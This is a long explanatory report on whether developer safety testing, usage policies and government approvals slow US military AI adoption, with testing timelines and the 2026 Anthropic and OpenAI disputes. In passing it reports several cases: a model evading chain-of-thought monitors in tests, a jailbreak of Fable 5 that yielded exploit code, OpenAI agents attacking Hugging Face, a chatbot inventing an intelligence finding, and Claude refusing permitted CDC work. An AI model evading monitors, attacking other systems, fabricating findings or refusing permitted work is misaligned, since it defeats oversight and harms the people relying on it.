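# Do corporate governance and release processes slow AI development and military adoption in an arms race?

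## What is the argument, and who makes it?

In the United States, private companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the military buys access to them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each supply the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) with a version of the model they sell to the public. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System platform to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

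A new model has to pass a good many checks before it reaches a command like that. The developer tests it for dangerous abilities. The vendor's contract may forbid some uses. Government officials have to approve the software for their networks, and the armed forces are supposed to try it out under realistic conditions. Some officials, executives and writers on AI safety hold that all this costs time that a country in an arms race does not have. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

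1. The United States and its rivals, China above all, are in an AI arms race.
2. Speed decides that race.
3. Companies' safety checks, vendors' terms and government approvals cost a significant amount of time.
4. Rivals bear fewer of these costs.
5. So the United States should cut them.

The list is a reconstruction. Each person who makes the argument gives only some of these lines, and at least one of them rejects the conclusion.

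The conclusion also requires that the checks prevent less harm than the delay causes, a premise the list leaves out. A slow check that rivals do without could still be worth keeping if dropping it would put a broken system in the field. The claim about rivals matters more to some proponents than to others. A general who wants new software sooner hardly needs it, because if speed decides the race, saving three months helps whether or not China's army wastes six. Someone who says caution is pointless relies heavily on it, and is making what writers on AI safety call the racing argument, that slowing down for safety is futile or harmful because a less careful rival will go ahead.

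### From training to use

Anthropic trains a model such as Claude by adjusting the model's internal numbers using very large amounts of text and other data. Staff then test the model for capabilities chosen according to the company's safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires before training or release continues. Dangerous capabilities include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Managers review the results and decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. The release process is the set of tests, reviews and decisions that take place after a model is finished and before customers can use it.

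Even after a model's public release, the military needs a contract to use it, and that contract includes the vendor's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. Anthropic's policy prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause instead, which would let the government use the model for anything the law permits, whatever the vendor's policy says. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in defence work. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, noted that the government had previously reserved this power for vendors such as Huawei that have links to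 adversaries.

AI systems also need security approval. An official has to grant a system an authorization to operate (ATO) before it may run on a US government network, and cloud services usually have to go through FedRAMP, a programme that vets them for federal use. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in a policy submission that this process takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent. Approval for one network does not carry over to another. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems in February 2026, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified ones. In May the department raised the number of frontier vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

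The military also conducts test and evaluation to check that a system works, and fails safely, under the conditions of its use. A chatbot that tidies up slides needs little testing, but weapons need much more. Pentagon directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous systems before deployment, though as Rosen pointed out, the directive is internal policy, not statute.

Last, a unit has to make the model part of its routine by connecting it to the right data, training people on it, and deciding what they may trust it with. The adoption lag is the time from a model's public release to its routine use by a military. A tool can have many users without being in routine use. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, opened in December 2025. A month later it had over 800,000 unique users, according to an official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing'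 for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Within five months the figure had passed 1.3 million, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. These are large numbers for a new tool, but they include anyone who tried it once, and they don't measure how many units plan operations with it.

The steps need not come in this order, either. A developer can build a custom model for national security customers that the public never sees. In a statement in Hindustan Times' *Tech giant Anthropic vs Pentagon over how much AI can be used*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was the first to do so.

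### Three speeds and a sum

The path from AI development to military adoption involves three speeds: how fast developers make models more capable, how fast they release them, and how fast a military puts them to use. People discussing an AI race tend to switch between these speeds, but evidence about one does not settle the others.

A country can lead in developing AI while trailing in its use. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in *Foreign Policy*, makes roughly this point about the United States and China. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind the American ones, according to data from the research organisation Epoch AI, while Beijing judges its progress by how widely its economy uses AI. Releasing models quickly can also work against a lead. Elbaum (2026) warned in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that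 adversaries don't need to break into Pentagon systems when they can harvest the logic of the publicly released models those systems are built on. They would do this by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If distillation works well, an American company that releases a model a month earlier also gives its rivals outputs to train on a month earlier.

A simple sum keeps the three apart:

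**age of a fielded model's capability = developer's distance behind the frontier + release delay + adoption lag**

"Age" here means the time since the leading developer first finished a model that good. Suppose a company is level with the frontier, so its distance is zero, and spends two months on its release process. The military then takes twelve months, the low end of OpenAI's figure for FedRAMP alone, so the capability is 14 months old on its first day of use. If the company abolished its release process, the age would fall to 12 months. If the company kept the process but the government approved the model in three months, as OpenAI says commercial buyers do, the age would fall to five months.

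If a rival's developers were six months behind but released models after two weeks, and its army took four months to adopt them, its troops would be using capability that was ten and a half months old, compared with 14 months for the Americans. All of these numbers except OpenAI's are invented, but the example shows where a capability lead (the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of another in model capability) enters the calculation, and how easily a long adoption lag can cancel it out.

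The sum is the capability's age on its first day of use. The capability then ages until a newer model replaces it, so a force that replaces its model every six months uses, on average, a capability three months older than the sum. The iteration cycle is the time it takes to field a system, learn from its use and field an improved version. A force could have a short adoption lag for its first model but a very long iteration cycle.

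The sum also leaves out how widely a model is used. If one targeting cell uses a model after a month and everyone else ignores it for three years, the adoption lag is, in some sense, short. Kane and Chaudhry think military competition depends more on how widely a force integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first.

### The defence officials

The fullest official version of the argument is a six-page strategy memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. It commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins."

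His reasoning is mostly about learning. He called cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables" and told the department to measure both. He wanted small teams to compete to put new tools in operators' hands, gather feedback within days and push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He also wanted programme managers to insist on modular designs, so that they could replace components as fast as the commercial market improved them. Future funding would depend on usage and mission impact figures.

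Hegseth then listed what he called blockers: data sharing, authorizations to operate (ATOs), test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. He wrote that officials should treat the trade-offs "as if we were at war". He set a target of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive requirements not set by statute. He also wrote that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the department than "the risks of imperfect alignment", a step that the five-line version of the argument leaves out. Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the term, give evidence for the comparison, or say how much delay any of the blockers causes.

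The memo's public text does not claim that rivals face fewer checks. GovCIO Media described the memo as a response to adversaries who do not operate under the same constraints, but the passage in question lists American strengths, including computing, capital markets and two decades of operational data. Hegseth also did not blame developers' safety testing for lost time. He treated the pace of commercial AI as what drives the race, and his 30-day deadline starts at public release, after the developer's release process has ended. His complaint about companies was that their usage policies limit lawful military applications.

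He took the arms race as given. Singh (2026) objected in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the phrase appears in a passage on system architecture, as a settled condition rather than a claim to argue for. That is a fair reading, though one wouldn't expect to find a defence of basic assumptions in a directive to subordinates.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The Air Force tied its data and AI strategies to the "Speed Wins" priority, according to the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. In January, Hegseth also criticized AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he meant Anthropic's models, citing a person familiar with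 his thinking.

President Trump put much of this into a directive for the whole national security establishment on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Readers disagree about how much caution it gives up, and passages in the text support both sides. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first, while Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* stresses the memorandum's restraints, including protections against models with undetected flaws. Kane and Chaudhry add that assurance (making sure that systems are reliable and controllable) is one of the memorandum's four pillars, but Trump named no office to do the work and directed no money to it, which probably matters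 more than the wording.

### The racing argument about developers

The other group of proponents focuses on the companies that build the models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly, leading to superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds people at intellectual work. A few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, so "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

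His analogy is the Gulf War. A coalition that he estimates had a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much. China could close the gap by building power supply and data centres faster than the United States, and by stealing algorithms or the trained models themselves. If it then applied "less caution", it could reach superintelligence before the United States. By caution he means both the good kind and "unreasonable regulation and delay".

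He comes close to arguing that American developers should keep their checks. He values a lead partly because the leader can use it to slow down, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the explosion to make sure the systems are safe. A two-year lead would leave room for that pause, but a two-month lead would not. He also wants the laboratories to accept far tighter security, which would be one more constraint on them.

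The argument depends mostly on the forecast of an intelligence explosion. Without one, the Gulf War comparison is of little use for judging a gap of three or six months. Lawfare also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. This financial interest is relevant, though it does not make him wrong.

Companies have cited the race when asking for lighter rules. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said that the American lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing", and pointed to R1, a model from China's DeepSeek. It counted 781 AI-related bills in US states that year and argued that such laws help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American firms than against Chinese ones. It also argued that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on anything while American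 ones lose the copyright protection of fair use.

Of the statements considered here, OpenAI's comes closest to claiming directly that rivals face fewer constraints, and OpenAI would have gained from the relief it asked for. But the submission is about law and government procedure, so it offers little support for the claim that developers' own safety checks are what slows America down. The delays for which OpenAI gave a length all arose outside the company: FedRAMP, the facility clearance required for classified work (a year or longer) and transmission lines for data centres (ten years or more).

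Someone can also believe in the race and still reject the argument's conclusion. In his February 2026 statement turning down the Pentagon's terms, Amodei said that Anthropic had cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party to defend America's lead, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue.

### The main replies

One reply is that the delay has other causes. Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon was right to clear away old barriers, but they argue that a shortage of policy, trained people and infrastructure now holds adoption back. A report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, points in a similar direction. It covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials on four of them said their requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible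 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets are guidance that projects can disregard, so they probably delayed those four very little. However, ten projects is a small sample, and the finding does not cover ATOs or contracting.

Another argument is that rivals face their own constraints. Even Aschenbrenner allowed that the Chinese government might decide that AI threatens the party and "impose stifling regulation", although he would not count on it. Commentators close to the Chinese state claim instead that China's fusion of military and civilian industry gives it an institutional advantage, but they have an obvious interest in saying so.

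Critics also reply that checks prevent worse delays. In the spring of 2026 a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had made up the finding. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The account rests on anonymous sources. If it is right, a short review prevented a confrontation with China that would have done far more harm than the delay. But that review consisted of people rereading a report shortly before the boarding, so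 the case for keeping a developer's release tests or a year-long network approval needs other evidence.

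## How much time do developers' safety checks and release decisions take?

Release tests take much less time than they did three years ago. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023. For models released since the start of 2025 whose testing times are public, outside testers had between three working days and four weeks. These figures don't measure how long testing delayed each release, which is what the racing argument is about.

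A test delays a release only if the model is otherwise ready. If a company runs a three-week test on an earlier version of the model during the last three weeks of training, the test does not delay the release. If the company starts the test after training ends and waits for the result, customers get the model three weeks later.

### From snapshots to sign-off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, describes the process. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model.) Anthropic saves copies of a model, called snapshots, at several points in training and runs automated capability evaluations on them. These evaluations are sets of tasks, in biology for instance, that show how much dangerous help the model could give. Anthropic runs some of them on a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide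 what the model can do. Most of this work can be done during training.

Red-teaming and uplift trials take longer than automated tests. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials measure how much better people do a task when they have the model. In one trial for Mythos Preview, participants tried to write workable plans for a biological catastrophe, and none produced a plan without critical flaws. Because this work takes so long, Anthropic did it on an earlier version of the model, then compared automated test scores to check that this version was about as capable as the released one.

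Running the slowest tests on an earlier version of a model keeps them from delaying the launch, but the testers never see the exact model that customers get. A former OpenAI technical employee called this bad practice, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI responded that the versions it tests are nearly identical to the final ones.

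Outside testers usually start late, when a model is nearly finished. They include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private groups such as METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own.

The developer also has to build safeguards, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. In the month before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its first generally available Mythos-class model, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer can begin this work during training, but it can't check that the safeguards work until it has a nearly finished model to test them on.

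The next step is sign-off. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the new model changes the company's published assessment of risk. Sign-off delays release because it has to wait for the evidence. A last round of outside testing also delays release if the company chooses to wait for it. The company may then stage the release, giving the model to selected partners before everyone else. In 2026, staging kept one class of model from the public for much longer than the outside tests in the table below took.

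Both companies have also added a check before their own staff use a new model. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before opening Mythos Preview to wide internal use. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of models like GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). These checks could slow development itself, because researchers use new models to help build the next ones, but a one-day wait won't slow it much.

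### Testing times since 2023

The table lists publicly known testing periods. The six months for GPT-4 and the "just days" for o3 come from a Financial Times report, as retold by The Decoder and by Investing.com in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The other entries come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model's help and spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong.

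| Model | Release | Testers | Testing or access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI and outside experts | Six months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from the dates |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | "Just days" |
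| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with first access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI | 8 days for UK AISI, a week for CAISI |
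| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 3 working days for UK AISI, a week for CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The list includes only models for which someone disclosed a duration, so it may not represent the industry. Only the GPT-4 and o3 figures cover the companies' in-house testing.

Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that it had become less thorough and had fewer resources. The Decoder attributes this to pressure to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. METR had two or three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, so not every tester was limited to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains some of the fall from six months,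 but it can't explain all of it if the people doing the testing say they had too little time.

In several of these cases, the launch date seems to have determined how long testers had, whereas the racing argument requires testing to determine the launch date. OpenAI's outside red-teaming of GPT-4o ran until late June 2024, about six weeks after the model went on sale. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026. It judged that proper experiments would take a significant amount of time and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model twelve days after Apollo received that first version. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the testing of Sonnet 4.5 as done on "fairly short notice".

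A worrying test result doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the text of its reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of bad behaviour. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors in tests where OpenAI pushed it to. OpenAI released the model and kept investigating, partly because in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That may have been the right decision, but it means we can't tell by counting a company's tests how long they delayed a release.

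Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is an appropriate length of outside testing for most serious risks. Of the models in the table released since 2025, only GPT-5 comes close. METR first got access to it 28 days before launch. If a company that now gives testers one week gave them four, and waited for the results each time, its releases would slip by three weeks. That is a fair upper estimate of the delay from testing to the European standard, since some of the testing could overlap with training.

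### The restricted releases of 2026

Release decisions have taken more time than tests. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company gave the model to a limited set of partners and announced that it would not make the model generally available. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public.

Limited release came six weeks after internal use began, and general release came nine weeks after that. For those 15 weeks, Anthropic had a Mythos-class model in use internally while the general public had none from the company. This is the clearest dated example of a gap between a developer's best internal and public models in early 2026, though one company's model can't represent the whole industry. Part of the gap was also development time rather than delay. The February version was an early one, so some of the first six weeks went to finishing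 it. Fable 5 was a newer model, so the next nine weeks went partly to development and partly to building safeguards.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave the partners access first so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic noted that its safety framework did not require holding the model back. Managers chose the delay, and a company with the same framework but different managers could have released the model in April.

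On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to trusted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The directive was the first known American use of export controls of this kind, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

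The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and customers regained access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the length of the episode at two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* put it at roughly three weeks.

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and in its view the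 Amazon technique only unlocked requests within that margin.

Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it still trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent coding work. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The Next Web reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

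This case fits the racing argument poorly. A government ordered the interruption after the company had finished its own checks, so a shorter release process wouldn't have prevented it. A longer one might have, if government testers had tried to break the safeguards before launch, but even that is uncertain because, by Anthropic's account, CAISI considered the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

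Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards). Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone else could find them. If companies and officials adopted such a scale, they would be less likely to take a model offline for weeks over a minor jailbreak.

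OpenAI's delay with GPT-6 Astra was shorter, and its safety framework contributed more to the delay. In early August, OpenAI announced that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level. The framework then required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

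OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after the August finding and began the rollout on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Counting from the August announcement, the extra testing delayed the model by at most about four weeks. Organisations in an OpenAI access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days".

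OpenAI released Astra but limited its most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers, and conceded that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Estimates of how much a release process slows adoption should include such restrictions, because a model can launch promptly while the function a particular customer wants stays locked.

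### Who had access in the meantime

Each of these models was in use while the public waited. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government organisations for testing. Its partners for defensive use formed a consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. During the Fable 5 suspension, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on 26 June, four days before clearing the public model. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* that the design company Canva had Astra before launch.

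A week of testing by a CAISI evaluator doesn't give a military command a tool it can use in operations, but these cases do show that a government can get access to a model that the public can't. The release delay that adds to the age of a military's fielded capability is the time until the developer will supply that military, which may be much shorter than the time until the public can sign up.

In at least one case, the Pentagon's own choices have mattered more than the release schedule. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the department affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra. The ban would still have stood if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

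### Government testing before release

Fable 5 was suspended ten days after President Trump signed an order meant to let the government examine such models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days from 2 June to set up a voluntary scheme, so the 1 August deadline came too late for Fable 5.

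Under the scheme, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, first uses a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order states that this part creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

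The 30 days are a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The period ends when the partners get access. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually comes after the partner phase, so ordinary customers can wait more than 30 days. If the partner phase lasted a month, for example, the public would wait up to two months. Less of that wait is extra delay if the developer uses it for tests and safeguards that it would have needed anyway.

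It is harder to say how voluntary this is in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but stresses the procedures behind it, including the NSA's classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. What happened to Fable 5 probably influences developers more than the legal wording, because a developer that has seen the Commerce Department force a rival's best model offline has a good reason to volunteer. Sobhan reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. At the end of June, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) still described the government's role as unsettled and ad hoc.

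Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) correctly attributes the testing scheme to the order. Some press accounts attribute the early-access window to NSPM-11, a memorandum Trump signed three days after the order. The memorandum's public text contains no such window, but it provides for a classified annex, which could contain more.

NSPM-11 requires procurement revisions within 120 days to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Under the two texts, government evaluators may see a model a month before the developer's other partners do, while most of the national security workforce gets it after the public. The White House treats procurement as a bigger obstacle for that workforce than the developer's release date.

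### Checks compared with training, chips and power

Comparing the checks with the time between models is one way to judge what share of development time they take up. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 29 months after GPT-4. METR first had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, so even if the launch had waited for METR for all four weeks, outside testing would account for about 3% of the interval. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and CAISI's one-week window was about 10% of that interval.

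These shares are rough. They leave out in-house tests and sign-off, which would raise them. But they also assume that every day of testing delayed the release and that work on a model starts only when its predecessor ships, and both assumptions make the shares too high. A frontier model's main training run generally takes months, and preparation for it can start well before the previous model is out. For ordinary releases, a few per cent to a tenth seems about right. The share can be much larger for restricted releases. Limited access took up nine of the 15 weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of a Mythos-class model and its first general release of one.

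It also matters whether the delays add up. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every T months and spends d months checking each one before release. If work on the next model goes on during the checks, the nth model reaches customers after

**nT + d months.**

If every check stops all other work, it reaches them after

**n(T + d) months.**

A developer that takes six months to build each model and a month to check it releases its tenth model after 61 months if it starts building the next model during the checks, and after 70 months if it waits for them to finish. The checks delay every release by one month in the first case, but in the second the delay grows by a month with each model.

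Most of the evidence fits the first case. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February and continued to develop the next generation while the public waited. The first formula omits the effect of a late release on revenue, which helps pay for the next model, and on customer feedback, which helps improve it. But delaying these is a smaller loss than stopping work.

Security measures inside a company can produce the second case. OpenAI wrote that stronger security for its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training and stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work item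 by item. This is better evidence for the racing argument than any testing window in the table, because the safeguards slowed research itself. But it isn't evidence against release tests, and the safeguards followed an attack on another company.

A shortage of chips or electricity lengthens T, the time it takes to produce each model, or limits how capable each model can be. The ten years or more that OpenAI gave for transmission lines can't be compared directly with four weeks of testing, because one power line serves many models and a developer that can't get a connection in one place may build elsewhere. But quicker sign-off doesn't help a company that lacks the computing power to train its next model. The government has a similar problem as a user, and NSPM-11 orders a plan within 90 days to give the national security agencies adequate access to advanced computing.

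Safety work also uses chips that could do something else. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever customers run Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Anthropic has promised the government a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Neither company has described these amounts in a way that allows a comparison with training, and they could slow development in a way that a count of testing days would not show.

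A developer that dropped its release checks entirely could probably launch most models a few days to four weeks earlier. That would be a noticeable gain, because the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. But if work on the next model continues during the checks, the developer would gain this time only once.

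## Have vendors' usage policies stopped military use of AI?

No vendor's usage policy is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a military operation. However, Claude has refused some tasks from government users, and a disagreement over two forbidden uses kept it off the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. Most of the recorded work stoppages came from the government's ban on Anthropic, which followed that disagreement.

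### How a restriction takes effect

A usage policy is a promise by the customer, so the model keeps working even if a military unit breaks that promise. The vendor can complain, sue or end the contract only after it finds out about the breach. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the department used the model. Such terms can't halt an operation that is under way, but months earlier they can lead a planner or a contractor's lawyer to decide against building something the policy forbids.

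Developers train models to decline certain requests, and these refusals take effect immediately. The model usually can't verify who is asking or why, so it may also refuse work that the contract allows. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to make the model usable there. A similar refusal could delay a task during a military operation, unless the user can rephrase the request, switch to another model or do the work by hand.

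A vendor can also cut off service, but how suddenly depends on where the model runs. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for all its customers in June 2026 because they reached the model through systems that Anthropic controlled. According to Lin's order, when Claude is used on a national security network, Anthropic hands the model to the department or a main contractor and can't access, alter or shut down that copy afterwards. Anthropic could decline to supply the next model, but the military would still have the ageing one.

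Accounts conflict on how Claude Gov, the military version, was monitored. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that it came with monitoring software that could refuse requests, and that Anthropic engineers working with the customer could monitor queries. Lin found that the software could not intervene and only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. Her finding deserves more weight because it rests on sworn evidence that the government did not rebut, whereas the blog post appeared within days of the February break and relied partly on private sources.

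### Google's exit and the looser policies that followed

Google was the best-known vendor to turn down military work before 2026. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, and Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

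Other contractors continued the programme after Google withdrew, and it led to Palantir's Maven Smart System, the platform through which US Central Command used Claude in the Iran war. NATO's Allied Command Operations also uses the platform, and Poland bought it in November 2026 for an estimated $300 million over five years, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the Pentagon somewhat, but the military kept the capability because other companies were willing to build it.

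Vendors loosened their policies well before Hegseth demanded it, and before the dispute with Anthropic. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on developing weapons. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, although its general terms forbade military use. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

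### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic was an early supplier of AI to the military. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those two limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

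The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The government would initially judge what is lawful. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth then ordered officials to put the clause into every contract for AI services.

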